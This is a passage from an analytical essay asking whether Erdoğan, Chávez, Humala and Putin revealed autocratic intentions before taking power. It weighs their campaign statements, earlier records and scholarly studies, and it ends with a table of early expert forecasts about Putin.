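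They kept much of the promise. Between 2002 and 2004 parliament passed nine packages of EU reforms. These reduced the National Security Council, which the generals had used to bring down Erbakan, to an advisory body and allowed a civilian to head it. In 2004 The New York Review of Books judged that Erdoğan had moved Turkey further toward democracy than it had come in the previous 25 years.

Even at the time, the reforms were visibly flawed as evidence of sincerity because they mostly took power from people who might have removed the AKP. Both a sincere democrat and an ambitious politician who needed the army out of the way would have welcomed that. Hintz observes that the areas where the European Commission found little progress, such as civilian control over military spending, posed no direct threat to the party. An official also told her that one package of constitutional amendments had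 nothing to do with the EU, but that the government needed to justify it as if it did.

The electoral law was a better test of the AKP's commitment to democracy. Parties with less than 10% of the national vote won no seats, a rule that had turned the AKP's third of the vote into nearly two-thirds of parliament. Lowering the threshold would have directly reduced the party's power, and the AKP left it unchanged throughout its reform years. Most governing parties would probably have done the same, so this is weak evidence of a secret plan. But it does mean that the party had not yet made a reform that a secret autocrat would have refused to make.

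### From the army's warning to the presidency

In April 2007 the AKP nominated Gül, whose wife wore a headscarf, for president, and the army posted a warning against the choice on its website. An ultimatum from the generals had been enough to end a government ten years earlier, but this time the army did not send in troops, and the AKP won 47% of the vote in July.

Jenkins (2008) reported in *Turkey's Constitutional Court Agrees to Hear AKP Closure Case* that on 14 March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the court to close the AKP and ban 71 of its members from politics, including Erdoğan and Gül. The threat was serious, since the court had by then closed 24 parties. Chislett (2021) describes the case as essentially ideological, with little hard evidence and a heavy reliance on newspaper statements. The court did not close the party, but a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment that August called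 the case only the second skirmish in a longer battle.

The government then targeted the judiciary. In September 2010 voters approved constitutional amendments that included changes to the make-up of the highest judicial bodies. Many liberals backed them under the slogan "Not enough, but yes". Many people now see the vote as a turning point in the AKP's consolidation of power. Both sides had a case, since these courts had repeatedly closed parties that people had voted for but were also among the few bodies still able to stop Erdoğan.

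In mid-2013 a small demonstration to save Gezi Park in Istanbul from a shopping development grew into nationwide protests, which the police put down harshly. That winter prosecutors opened a corruption inquiry into people close to the government. The AKP called it a coup attempt by followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who had until recently been its allies. *The Means Matter As Much For Democracy As The Ends*, a January 2014 post on the blog Ottomans and Zionists, grants that claim for the sake of argument but still finds no democratic excuse for reassigning hundreds of police officers and prosecuting eight television channels.

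In June 2015 a strong vote for a pro-Kurdish party threatened the AKP's majority for the first time. The peace process with Kurdish militants collapsed, and Erdoğan turned to the ultranationalists for votes. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup, which Hazama attributes to the Gülen movement, and the government then purged the state under emergency powers. In 2017 the government won a referendum on a presidential system that concentrated executive authority in Erdoğan's hands.

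### Plan, conversion or opportunity

Many secularists believe that Erdoğan followed a plan. In the 2008 indictment, the prosecutor argued that the AKP's founders had learned from earlier party closures and that the party "uses democracy to reach its goal, which is installing Shariah in Turkey" (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2008). The order of events fits this theory, since Erdoğan weakened the army first, then the courts, and only then built the presidency. But a politician with no plan would probably also have dealt with his most dangerous opponent first. Proving that he had a plan would require a record from before 2002 that sets out the later steps, such as a diary, minutes or a note of a private conversation made at the time. The prosecutor, like MEMRI, relied on public statements, most of which come from years when Erdoğan was hiding very little.

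Koru believed in 2002 that the moderation was genuine, and the liberals who voted yes in 2010 acted on a similar belief. If they were right, one would expect Erdoğan to have accepted limits on himself while he was secure, and to have changed after some identifiable shock. The best candidate for such a sacrifice is his opening to the Kurds, which included cultural rights and, from 2012, peace talks, and which carried real political risk. But he dropped it when Kurdish voters deserted him, which makes it look more like a bid for their support. Hintz notes that the liberals later criticised the party, though few directly admitted that they had been wrong to trust it.

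Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, give more weight to the struggle between the leader and the opposition. They compare Turkey with four other countries and argue that leaders who weaken constraints on their power "may not initially intend to upend democratic institutions". Neither side knows how far the other will go, and an opposition that tries to remove a leader before the next election, for instance by getting sympathetic judges to outlaw his party, can make a breakdown more likely. Cleary and Öztürk count Turkey among the countries where this happened, but they also regard Erdoğan's "intense authoritarian ambition" as instrumental in the breakdown.

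In Hazama's account, Erdoğan began to present election victories as the only source of legitimacy, and his opponents as obstacles, only after the danger from the secular elite had passed. If he had acted only in self-defence, he should have eased off at that point. Threats help explain the timing of the measures after 2013, but opportunity better explains the overall direction. On this reading, the title of the review essay *Turkey's Islamists Accidental Democrats* suits the early years, because the reforms were real but depended on circumstances that made democracy useful to the reformers.

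Opportunity best explains when Erdoğan acted, but it doesn't show what he wanted in 2002. A man who vaguely wanted power and had no plan would have left much the same record as a patient schemer. Hintz, who has traced the process in detail, declines to say whether Erdoğan planned his rise or was corrupted by power.

If the AKP's founders had shared a plan for one-man rule, one would expect them to have stayed to carry it out. But Ali Babacan, a founder who ran economic policy for much of the party's time in office, and Ahmet Davutoğlu, a former prime minister, left and set up rival parties in 2019 and 2020. Their departure is poor evidence of what they knew or objected to earlier, because they broke with Erdoğan only after the presidential system was in place. Gül is a closer comparison, because he had been Welfare's foreign-policy spokesman and shared Erdoğan's political upbringing. He served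 as president until 2014 without trying to turn the office into a centre of personal power. A past in political Islam evidently did not lead all of them to seek one-man rule.

### An Islamic state and one man's rule

Most early warnings about Erdoğan concerned religion. His critics feared he would restrict alcohol, swimsuit advertisements and unveiled women, and that he threatened the secular legal order itself. More than twenty years later, President Erdoğan dominates the courts, the media and the security forces, but Turkey does not have sharia. He did promote religion in public life, and *A Religious Party Takes Hold* argues that he and the AKP became more Islamist and more authoritarian together as their power grew. But whether a leader is an Islamist does not by itself determine whether he will accept losing an election.

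Most of the secularists who now say they saw it coming made no such forecast. Many of them also did not object to unelected power if the army held it. Journalists later lost their jobs under Erdoğan or faced charges under a law against insulting Turkishness, methods that earlier governments had also used.

Before 2003, there was much less evidence about Erdoğan's desire for personal power. A grocer who had known him since childhood told Fisher that he wanted to win at everything, as many politicians do. His remark that the people are sovereign only on polling day was a complaint about Turkish democracy when he made it, though it reads uncomfortably now. There was also some evidence against such ambition. *The Debate of Islam and Modernity in the Turkish Experience* (Levant News, 2025), a late and rather weak source, says the reformers who left Virtue in 2001 promised teamwork in place of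 the blind obedience Erbakan had demanded. If they did, that was their most relevant promise to what followed, and hardly anyone discussed it. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Erdoğan as a first among equals at the AKP's founding who in time "became the party".

Once Erdoğan had a record in office, critics rightly warned about his use of power. A column in Hürriyet, *Democratically elected autocracy*, attacked his treatment of critical newspapers and his claim that the pro-government ones, including those of a company run by his son-in-law, were neutral. Its criticism had little to do with Islam.

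### What a careful observer could have concluded in 2002

Such an observer had good reason to believe that in the mid-1990s Erdoğan wanted a more Islamic state and saw democracy as a means to it. His new position might have been sincere, but his statements since 1999 could not settle the matter, because the law would have punished him for saying anything else. Confidence either way was unjustified, and so was predicting one-man rule, because there was almost no specific evidence for it.

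Voting for him was defensible. The established parties had presided over corruption and an economic collapse. In *The AKP and Normalizing Democracy in Turkey*, Insel saw the election result as an unexpected chance to leave behind the authoritarian order the generals had imposed after 1980. Even the secularist opposition said that month that it would support lifting political bans, according to a US embassy press digest in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

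The observer could also have predicted Erdoğan's behavior in the near term. Cüneyt Ülsever, a Hürriyet columnist who had covered Erdoğan for ten years, told the Los Angeles Times that Erdoğan "smells what power means" and knew he had to stay on good terms with the army, business and the secularists (*Turkish Vote Gives Rise to Speculation*). Ülsever did not know whether Erdoğan's beliefs had changed, but thought him wise enough not to show them. The political scientist Metin Heper likewise expected the army to clamp down if Erdoğan went too far.

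Both men were in effect predicting that Erdoğan would stay moderate for as long as someone could punish him if he did not. But the AKP was promising to take the army out of politics, and the EU wanted the same thing. Observers in November 2002 could therefore have seen that the army, the main check on Erdoğan, was due to lose its political power. The change would be widely and, for the most part, rightly welcomed, but nobody had yet said which courts, newspapers or rival parties would be strong enough to take the army's place.

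## Chávez's coup attempt, Havana speech and moderate campaign

Hugo Chávez had far less to hide than Erdoğan did. On 4 February 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he led part of the army against Venezuela's elected president, Carlos Andrés Pérez. The coup failed within a day, and he took responsibility for it on national television. Voters knew this when 56% of them chose him in December 1998. His critics have since cited a speech he gave in Havana in 1994 as evidence of a hidden plan. But he was quite open about wanting an elected assembly to write a new constitution, and he would use that assembly to break up the old institutions.

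### From the barracks to Havana

Chávez set up a secret movement of army officers in the early 1980s. In Frontline's *The Hugo Chavez Show*, the biographer Alberto Barrera describes Chávez swearing an oath at the tree where Simón Bolívar, who freed much of South America from Spain, had sworn his own.

The plotters' plans for power are harder to establish. In an account on the website La Fogata, Chávez says that before the revolt they had drafted decrees to summon a constituent assembly, after reading proposals by a group of Venezuelan intellectuals who cited Colombia's example. He gave this account later, when he had good reason to present the coup as an early attempt at democratic renewal. Somewhat better evidence comes from his time in prison. *Legitimación política de la Revolución Bolivariana en el discurso político* (García Rivero, 2015) describes a clandestine text from Yare jail, written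 some months after the revolt, that already contains a timetable leading to an elected assembly. He therefore had this part of the plan years before he ran for president.

President Rafael Caldera pardoned Chávez in 1994, and Chávez flew to Cuba that December. Fidel Castro met him at the foot of the aircraft steps. Chávez said that he did not deserve the honour but hoped to one day, according to Cuba Solidarity Campaign's *The encounter, two decades later* (2016). Castro predicted in a speech for the occasion that there would be many men like Chávez (quoted in the prologue to Castro's *Venezuela y Chávez*, 2006).

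Chávez spoke for 40 minutes without a script. PanAm Post, which is fiercely hostile to him, summarises the speech in an opinion piece and links to the video. He told the Cubans that his comrades had spent ten years organising inside the army and had sworn to give their lives to a revolutionary movement. He said they would split Venezuelans into those who voted under the existing system and those who rejected it, and use the second group to demand a constituent assembly. They had not ruled out using the army's weapons if they didn't get one, and he claimed that more than 80% of the army was with them. He said the project would take 20 to 40 years and extend to the rest of Latin America.

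The article quotes the most alarming passages in its own translation, so its tone deserves some distrust, although anyone can check the quotations against the recording. None of those passages concerns how long Chávez himself would govern or what would happen to judges and newspapers. A party can have a 40-year programme and still leave office when it loses an election. The remark about weapons is much worse. Chávez made it less than three years after he had used them, and Barrera says he still believed in an armed solution until the veteran politician Luis Miquilena persuaded him to stand for election.

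### What he said in 1998

As a candidate, Chávez sounded very different. He told a television interviewer that he was not a socialist and wanted to go beyond both socialism and "savage capitalism". The day before the vote, he assured Jorge Ramos of the American network Univision that he would hand over power after five years, or sooner if he failed. He also said he would nationalise nothing and keep private television private. He agreed that Cuba was a dictatorship but would not condemn it.

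| Subject | Havana, 1994 | Campaign, 1998 | In office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent assembly | The movement's main demand | His main promise | Began work in 1999 |
| Armed force | Not ruled out | Not justified against Caldera's government | He kept calling elections and referendums |
| Cuba and socialism | Cuba as a model of dignity | "I'm not a socialist" | He embraced socialism in 2005 |
| Time in power | A project of 20 to 40 years | Five years at most | Six-year terms from 1999, no term limits from 2009 |
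| Property and television | Not in the quoted passages | Both safe | Nationalisations, and no new licence for the channel RCTV, in 2007 |

Chávez's Havana speech was not necessarily more sincere than his moderate campaign just because it was more alarming. He may have changed his mind, or at least his method, in the four years between them. He was also a guest of the Cuban government in 1994, and a politician who flatters voters may flatter his hosts as well.

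A better test is to compare what Chávez told opposing audiences in the same year. *Backsliding by surprise* (Kronick, Plunkett and Rodriguez, 2023) cites his 1998 speech to Fedecámaras, Venezuela's main business federation. He told the businesspeople they lived in a "moribund democracy", accused his opponents of putting make-up on rot, and proposed the constituent assembly. So he did not soften his plans for the political system even for people who had a great deal to lose from upheaval.

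Telling different audiences different things is generally weak evidence of concealed autocratic ambition, because nearly all politicians do it. In an invented example, 90% of closet autocrats and 60% of sincere politicians do this, and one politician in ten is a closet autocrat. Catching a politician doing it then raises the probability that he is a closet autocrat only from 10% to 14%. A direct contradiction about giving up power would be much stronger evidence. If 30% of closet autocrats and 5% of sincere politicians promised one audience that they would leave office and told another that they would stay, discovering such a contradiction would raise the probability to 40%.

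Chávez's known shifts before 1999 concerned Cuba, socialism and armed struggle. They are good evidence that he was playing down his sympathies, but weaker evidence that he already meant to rule without checks. Even his economic programme was partly public. *Agenda Alternativa Bolivariana* (Chávez Frías, 1996), published two years before he told Ramos that he would nationalise nothing, had chapters on the role of the state and on who should own and manage productive industry.

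### An assembly that could mean anything

Venezuelans in 1998 could imagine a constituent assembly as an ordinary democratic device, like the one Colombia had used to write its 1991 constitution. They could also imagine one that, while it sat, claimed authority over the congress and courts it was about to replace.

On 18 October Chávez gave an hour-long interview to Marcel Granier, a network executive who hosted the talk show *Front Page*. Granier asked which of the people's problems the assembly would solve. Chávez replied that man does not live by bread alone, and that the assembly's only purpose was to transform the political system. Jobs, he said, depended on the government and investors. He promised to curb a presidency that still felt "imperial", appoint a prime minister and move power from Caracas to the regions. He also proposed a fourth branch of government.

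Taken literally, this plan would have placed more checks on the president. Chávez's main opponent, Henrique Salas Römer, had championed decentralisation as a state governor, and Salas Römer's communications director later said that Chávez had appropriated the idea. Several veterans of the decentralisation movement joined Chávez's campaign, which made his version of the idea more believable.

Granier also asked why he would not reform the constitution through Congress. Chávez called the question a trap and said that the country needed a "fast track" based on the will of the people. This was probably the most revealing answer in the interview, because a leader who can bypass elected legislators by appealing to the people can do it again. But the answer was also reasonable if one thought that Congress was part of the problem, as many serious people did. The Academia de Ciencias Políticas y Sociales,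 the country's academy of political and social sciences, invited Chávez and the other candidates to lecture that year. Its introduction to the lectures, *Los candidatos presidenciales ante la ACPS* (2007), describes the crisis of the political system as terminal.

Kurowski (1999), in the January column *Excited about the Constituent Assembly 2000*, recalls that he first thought ordinary reforms would be enough. He became a "fervent and enthusiastic defender" of the assembly because it was by then almost certain to happen. Toro (2023), in *Date with history*, recalls election day as a moment when many dared to hope. Few people seem to have asked who could stop the assembly once it had a popular mandate, or what would happen if one side won nearly all its seats.

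### Who voted for him

Kronick and colleagues argue that Chávez moved the contest from left against right to change against stability, and offered an upheaval in the country's institutions as a way to deepen democracy. By contrast, many explanations of elected autocrats start from class or ideology, holding that poor voters accept weaker checks on power in return for redistribution, or that partisans forgive their own side for breaking the rules. If either were right, Chávez should have drawn his support mainly from one side of Venezuelan society.

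Their first test uses district-level results, many digitised from printed volumes, for 287 districts in twelve presidential elections between 1958 and 2012. They measure how closely the geographic pattern of later votes matched that of the 1958 vote for Acción Democrática (AD), one of the two parties that dominated Venezuelan politics for decades. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

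| Election | Whose vote | Correlation with AD's 1958 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | AD | 0.86 |
| 1993 | AD | 0.54 |
| 1998 | Chávez | −0.02 |
| 2006 | Chávez | 0.34 |
| 2012 | Chávez | 0.44 |

The geographic pattern of voting was nearly stable for 35 years, broke down in 1998, and then largely returned, with Chávez in AD's place. The rural district of Unión had given AD 82% of its vote in 1958. In 1998 it was among the 4% of districts least favourable to Chávez, but by 2012 it was well within the half where he was strongest. The city of Maracaibo moved in the opposite direction. By 2012, the geography of Chávez's support resembled AD's historical vote more than his own 1998 vote.

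The second test uses education to measure social class. Kronick and colleagues compare survey vote shares among college graduates (or high-school graduates, in the oldest surveys) and people who had not finished primary school, for AD up to 1993 and for Chávez afterwards. The more educated were much less likely to vote for AD, and in 2006 and 2012 they were much less likely to vote for Chávez. In 1998 and 2000 the difference for Chávez was about zero.

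People misreport their votes, so Kronick and colleagues also matched the electoral register to social-security records to find the share of voters at each voting booth who had held formal jobs. Each election had roughly 23,000 booths, with an average of 590 voters per booth. In 1998 Chávez did slightly better at booths where more voters had held formal jobs. By 2006 he did 30 percentage points worse at the booths with the most formal workers than at those with the fewest, and by 2012 the gap was 40 points. These records only start in 1998, so the comparison with earlier decades depends on the surveys, some of which asked people to recall an earlier vote.

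For the third test, Kronick and colleagues counted words in Granier's one interview with Chávez and his three with Salas Römer. Chávez used terms related to the constituent assembly 3.35 times per thousand words and terms related to poverty 1.86 times. Salas Römer's figures were 1.93 and 2.50. Kronick and colleagues write that both men talked more about institutions than about poverty, but their own figures show the opposite for Salas Römer. They concede that four interviews are too few to settle much. Granier also chose the questions, and he pressed Chávez on the assembly.

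Together, the tests are strong evidence against the claim that the poor or the left elected Chávez in 1998 in exchange for redistribution. They are less conclusive about what his voters believed. Kronick and colleagues infer from the coalition's short life that people "did not get what they voted for". But Chávez also changed what he offered. In his second term he had a socialist programme and oil-boom revenue to spend, and either could have attracted the rural poor and driven away the middle class even if no one had misjudged him in 1998.

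The election of July 2000 is also some evidence against the idea that Chávez took voters by surprise. By then the new constitution was in force and the assembly had replaced the old Congress and Supreme Court, but Chávez won nearly 60% of the vote and still drew support evenly from more and less educated voters. Kronick and colleagues reply that even a finished constitution leaves people unsure how it will work, and that he gained most from decrees that never went to a vote. This is plausible for the details, but it's harder to believe that voters hadn't noticed the closing of Congress, and many of them presumably approved.

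The study is also closer to the formal models of concealment than it appears. Kronick and colleagues contrast their account with that of Chiopris and colleagues, in which, as they read it, the autocrat relies on stealth. But in the version of that model that Grillo and colleagues describe, voters see the reform clearly and are uncertain only about the government proposing it. Venezuelans were in much the same position, except that they were also unsure about the reform, because Chávez had promised a weaker presidency and left most of the rest vague.

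### What the coup had already shown

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt think Venezuelans had enough warning about Chávez. *How Democracies Die* includes the coup attempt in his "obvious antidemocratic record", and the experts who later rated his party on its conduct before the 1998 election evidently agreed. Their case is strong, because the coup attempt was better evidence of his intentions than his promises were. He had risked his life and other people's to overrule the voters' choice of president.

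Chávez said his coup attempt was justified only because Pérez had sent troops against rioters in 1989, and the troops had killed hundreds of civilians. When an interviewer asked whether a coup against the unpopular Caldera would be legitimate, he said no, because Caldera had not ordered soldiers to fire on the people. The principle is at least coherent, but it left Chávez a good deal of discretion because he decided for himself when it applied.

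Venezuelans also knew of rebels who had become democrats. Teodoro Petkoff had fought as a guerrilla and by the 1990s was among the country's most committed defenders of democracy. Damarys Canache, whose research Kronick and colleagues summarise, compared surveys from 1995 and 1998. In 1995, most of Chávez's supporters came from the minority of Venezuelans who were ambivalent about democracy. By 1998, at least half of his supporters were firmly committed to it. Canache concludes that he had persuaded many voters that he was another converted militant. Petkoff was not persuaded and opposed Chávez vehemently. He had other reasons for doing so, since he had served in Caldera's government, but his own past also made him unusually well placed to judge whether a former rebel had become a democrat.

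Observers could agree on every fact about the coup attempt and still reach different conclusions about Chávez. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people start out thinking that one politician in ten is secretly a would-be autocrat. The first believes that would-be autocrats are 20 times as likely as sincere reformers to lead a coup against an elected government, and so raises the probability that Chávez is one to 69%. The second remembers the people killed in 1989, thinks an honest officer might well have rebelled, and puts the ratio at 3, which gives 25%. That person may reasonably vote for Chávez if the alternative is the parties that had presided over two decades of decline. Observers did disagree in this way, and because they disagreed about how to judge Pérez, no further information about Chávez's past would have resolved it.

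His opponents made matters worse by inventing evidence. An influential attack advertisement included a supposed recording of Chávez promising to fry the heads of AD's supporters in oil. The electoral council took the advertisement off the air after an actor admitted he had made the recording. Chávez then told audiences that nobody would need to fake violent language if he really used it. Caracas Chronicles' *Fake News Before That Was Even A Thing* (2018) reports that his share in the polls rose from 41.6% in September to 49.6% in November. One can't attribute the rise to the fake recording, but it gave him an easy answer to critics who could point to a real coup attempt.

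### From the assembly to unlimited re-election

Voters elected the assembly in July 1999. Chávez's allies won a majority of the votes and, because of the electoral rules, more than nine-tenths of the seats. In June, before the election, Gómez Calcaño and Patruyo (1999) wrote in *Venezuela* that it was not easy to tell how deep the break with the past would go, or in which direction.

Voters approved the new constitution in December. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed a second consecutive term, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). It also abolished the Senate, gave the military more power and added a clause on "truthful information" that worried journalists, according to another CPJ report. It did not include a prime minister, but it did create new branches of government, as Chávez had promised, and it let citizens force a vote on removing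 the president halfway through a term. The recall provision was a real concession. His opponents used it in 2004, but he won the vote, and officials later used the list of petitioners to deny people jobs.

The most drastic steps bypassed voters. A week after the referendum, the assembly decreed a transitional regime, dismissed Congress and the Supreme Court, and filled the vacant posts itself. Kronick and colleagues note that such decrees alienated even some of the constitution's authors. In 2004 Chávez's majority in the legislature enlarged the new supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the added seats with supporters. Institutional Investor's *Understanding Hugo* reports that he answered the charge of concentrating power by saying Venezuela was leaving behind a tyranny that had worn "a mask of democracy".

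After his re-election in 2006, Chávez announced that the constitution he had called for was now an obstacle. He wanted to redraft it so that capitalism "finishes dying", The Washington Times (2007) reported. RCTV, Granier's network, lost its place on the airwaves in May 2007. That December, voters narrowly rejected Chávez's proposals, which would have ended presidential term limits. He accepted the result, put term limits to another vote fourteen months later and won.

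In 2004 Chávez told ministers, governors and mayors that he had relied on a master plan ever since leaving prison, according to a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Caracas (2004). Colleagues also told Barrera that Chávez planned everything in advance, even his outbursts. But Chávez made his own claim while ordering those officials to write plans of their own, and a leader in that position likes to look far-sighted. Even after writing a biography of him, Barrera told Frontline that he was not sure which Chávez was the real one. The record supports a long-held plan to replace the constitution, but the earliest firm sign that he wanted to stay in office longer himself is the change to the presidential term in 1999, when he was already president.

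### Why Ollanta Humala left on time

In October 2000 another lieutenant colonel, Ollanta Humala, led a few dozen soldiers in a revolt against Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori. The revolt failed, and Congress granted him amnesty. He ran for president in 2006 with Chávez's open support, promised a constituent assembly and lost in the second round. In 2011 he ran again as a moderate, swore on a Bible to respect democracy and the limit on his term, and won. He governed cautiously and left office on schedule in July 2016.

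In 2011, Humala was a former military rebel and friend of Chávez who had recently changed his tone, and many Peruvians feared a second Venezuela. But his record already differed from Chávez's in two visible ways. Humala had rebelled against a president who had shut down Congress in 1992 and had just begun a third term after a widely condemned election, so his revolt was much weaker evidence of contempt for voters than Chávez's coup attempt. He had also dropped the constituent assembly. His first-round programme in 2011 still called for a new constitution, but he replaced that programme before the second round because he needed centrist votes.

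A promise made to win votes is weak evidence of what a candidate intends. Humala's promise not to call a constituent assembly was slightly stronger evidence than most, because he was giving up the means of concentrating power. Chávez had offered reassurance about everything except the assembly. Humala's retreat also left him dependent on centrist allies in Congress, where his own list had won only 47 of 130 seats, and they could have deserted him if he had broken his promise.

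The two men faced similar formal limits. Both began without a majority in Congress, and both countries' constitutions barred a president from serving two terms in a row. But Venezuelans had lived through two decades of economic decline and wanted new institutions, so Chávez could bypass the old ones with a referendum. Peru had enjoyed years of strong growth, and Humala won just over 51% of the vote against Fujimori's daughter Keiko, some of it from people who were voting against her. With so little enthusiasm behind him, he was unlikely to win a referendum on a new constitution, and his popularity later fell a long way.

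These conditions probably explain most of the difference in outcome. They may also explain some of the difference in aims, since losing in 2006 and seeking centrist votes in 2011 led Humala to drop his plan for a constituent assembly. It is impossible to know whether he would have followed Chávez's path if he had won in 2006. He made no serious attempt to extend his term, which counts in his favour, but less so because he would have been unlikely to succeed.

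Humala did hide where some of his campaign money came from. In April 2025 a Peruvian court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for laundering illegal contributions, and found that some of them had come from Chávez's government.

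## Putin's short public record and the backers who chose him

In practice, a small circle around President Boris Yeltsin chose Vladimir Putin as Russia's next ruler. Yeltsin made him prime minister in August 1999 and acting president on the last day of that year, and voters elected him in March 2000. Russians had less than eight months to learn about him before they voted, whereas Venezuelans had known about Chávez's coup attempt for almost seven years when they elected him.

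### What there was to read in August 1999

Putin served in East Germany as an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. He then worked for Anatoly Sobchak, the liberal mayor of St Petersburg, until Sobchak lost an election in 1996. By 1997 Putin had a job in the Kremlin, and in 1998 Yeltsin put him in charge of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the KGB's main successor. He had never run for office, so nobody could compare his conduct with a manifesto or a voting record.

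Weeks before the presidential election, New Statesman (2000) described Putin as a man who had lacked any public persona six months earlier. CEPA's *Life Sentence* recalls foreign observers in Moscow playing "join the dots" with his biography. They took his coming from St Petersburg, a liberal-minded city, as a good sign. His years in the KGB suggested the opposite, but less clearly than one might think. Lilia Shevtsova, a Russian political analyst who wrote *Putin's Russia* during his first term, notes that many people moved between the security services and the liberals in those years. Sergei Stepashin, his predecessor as prime minister, started as a democrat and later ran a security service.

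The one unflattering document in Putin's record came from a commission of St Petersburg's city council, led by Marina Salye, which examined export licences from his office in 1992. Firms were supposed to sell raw materials abroad and bring back food for the city, but most of the food never came. The commission wanted Putin dismissed, but Sobchak kept him. Putin later blamed the firms. The affair is evidence of carelessness or corruption, but it is little help in judging whether he wanted power without checks.

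Two other episodes concern loyalty. In November 1997 Putin helped Sobchak, who was facing a corruption investigation, leave secretly for Paris on a chartered plane. (Shevtsova writes that Putin used his position as head of the FSB, but he did not get that job until the following year.) In the spring of 1999 he helped discredit the prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov, when Yeltsin's allies were deserting him. Both times, Putin took a personal risk to protect a patron from the law. Yeltsin wrote in his memoirs that he had "great respect" for the man who rescued Sobchak, but the memoirs came out after the election.

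### The millennium article and the open letter

On 30 December 1999, the day before Yeltsin resigned, a newspaper published a long article under Putin's name, *Russia at the Turn of the Millennium* (Putin, 1999). In it, he called for a strong state and said that Russia would not soon, if ever, become a second edition of the United States or Britain. He also rejected totalitarianism and any official ideology, writing that dictatorships pass and only democratic systems last. He promised a stronger judiciary and a civil society able to monitor the authorities, and saw no urgent need to amend the constitution. His warning that the main threat to human rights and democracy comes from the executive is now the most striking passage.

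Much of this may not have been his own thinking, since Götz (2000) reports that a think tank founded that month had apparently drafted the text. Even so, outsiders had almost nothing else to judge him by. Shenfield (2000), in *Reading between the lines to understand Putin*, was reminded of Soviet times, when people had to search a new leader's published words for hints.

Putin's open letter to voters appeared on 25 February 2000, and Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Sends Voters an Open Letter* (2000) summarised it the same day. He wrote that the state must set equal rules for everyone and obey them itself, that rival clans should not use state institutions against each other, and that "the stronger the state, the freer the individual". Haseldine's *The promise Putin made to Russia* (2025) quotes two further passages, in which he said that the press "is free and it will forever be free" and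 accused people who feared a dictatorship of "scaremongering". Voters learned little else from him because, according to The Nation's *Who Is Putin?*, he flatly refused to reveal his domestic policies before the election.

The strong-state passages may be no more sincere than the democratic ones. After a decade of unpaid wages and crime, a strong state was popular, so even an insincere candidate had good reason to promise one. Neither theme hurt him politically. President Bill Clinton told him by telephone on New Year's Day that his first statements were "very encouraging for the future of Russian democracy", according to The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2000). Clinton may have believed this, or he may have been being polite in his first call to the new leader of a nuclear power.

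### Television, governors and tycoons

By the time of the letter, Putin had been in government for six months, and his actions there were better evidence than what he wrote. In September 1999 bombs in apartment buildings killed about 300 people. He blamed Chechens and sent the army into Chechnya, where it killed many civilians. Shevtsova reports that between 61% and 70% of Russians approved of the war that winter, and the war made him the favourite to succeed Yeltsin.

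The Kremlin also used television against its opponents. According to McFaul's *Indifference to Democracy* (2000), Putin and his allies created a party, Unity, in October 1999 and won nearly a quarter of the vote in December, while state channels ran a barrage of negative advertising against its rivals. Andrei Babitsky, a radio reporter in Chechnya, had suffered for coverage that the Kremlin disliked. So when Putin promised a free press, readers already had some reason to doubt him. He won the presidency in March 2000 with almost 53% of the vote, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Report on the Russian Presidential Elections March 2000* (2000).

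Putin moved against the governors first. In May he divided the country into seven zones and put his own representatives above the governors (introduction to Berezovskii 2000, *An open letter to Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*). That summer he pushed through laws that took away the governors' seats in the upper house of parliament and let the president dismiss those who broke federal law. He argued that only a strong central state could protect democratic freedoms (Conant 2000, *Russia*). His argument had some basis, since some governors ran their provinces like private estates and many regional laws contradicted the constitution. Readers of the millennium article could have expected such a move.

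The treatment of Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned NTV, a television channel critical of the Kremlin, is harder to reconcile with the letter. Four days after Putin's inauguration, armed police raided Gusinsky's company. In June prosecutors jailed him for several days, and in July he agreed to sell his media holdings to the state-controlled Gazprom in return for an end to the criminal case. Putin's press minister endorsed the deal. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the state had misused his detention to force a sale. Gusinsky owed Gazprom a great deal of money, so the commercial dispute was real, but Putin had promised that nobody would use state institutions in such disputes.

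The Kremlin next put pressure on Boris Berezovsky, a tycoon who had helped to promote Putin. By September he had announced that he would give up his shares in ORT, the most widely watched channel, because of this pressure, according to The Moscow Times' *Berezovsky the Victim of His Own Designs*. Businessmen who stayed out of politics mostly kept their companies, but Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the oil magnate who funded opposition parties, went to prison in 2003. The Kremlin evidently did not treat businessmen equally, and obedience had a lot to do with who suffered.

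Putin acted on his call for a strong state within weeks of taking office and broke his promise about the press within months. These actions would have helped anyone still unsure about him in February 2000, but they came after the vote.

### Ten forecasts from 1999 to 2001

*Putin Predictions of Yore* (Schaffner, 2019) collects specialists' early comments on Putin for Russia Matters, a project at Harvard. One of its eleven entries, from the Russia scholar Angela Stent, begins only in 2002, which leaves ten for judging how specialists read the evidence at the time.

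| Forecaster | Date | View of Putin or his rule | Warned of authoritarian rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Graham, former US diplomat | December 1999 | Won the parliamentary vote at great cost to democratic norms; beliefs unknown | Borderline |
| Ian Bremmer and Boris Nemtsov, analyst and Russian politician | January 2000 | No liberal democrat, but Russia should gradually develop checks and balances | No |
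| Richard Pipes, historian | January 2000 | Danger of authoritarianism fused with nationalism, though he may prove pragmatic | Yes |
| Daniel Yergin and Thane Gustafson, energy and Russia analysts | January 2000 | Careful and courteous; a democrat who believes in a strong state, by his own account | No |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, last Soviet leader | January 2000 | Will protect the oligarchs and soon lose popularity | No |
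| Zbigniew Brzezinski, former US national security adviser | January 2000 | His rise is the work of antidemocratic forces | Yes |
| William Safire, columnist | January 2000 | Will be tempted to suppress dissent with the security service and controlled media | Yes |
| Anatol Lieven, journalist and analyst | March 2000 | Strong chance of a more authoritarian direction, but limited capacity to change Russia | Yes |
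| Graham Allison, political scientist | March 2000 | Brutally realistic, with modern and moderate ambitions for Russia | No |
| Fiona Hill, Russia scholar | Late 2001 | Wants economic development and integration into world markets | No |

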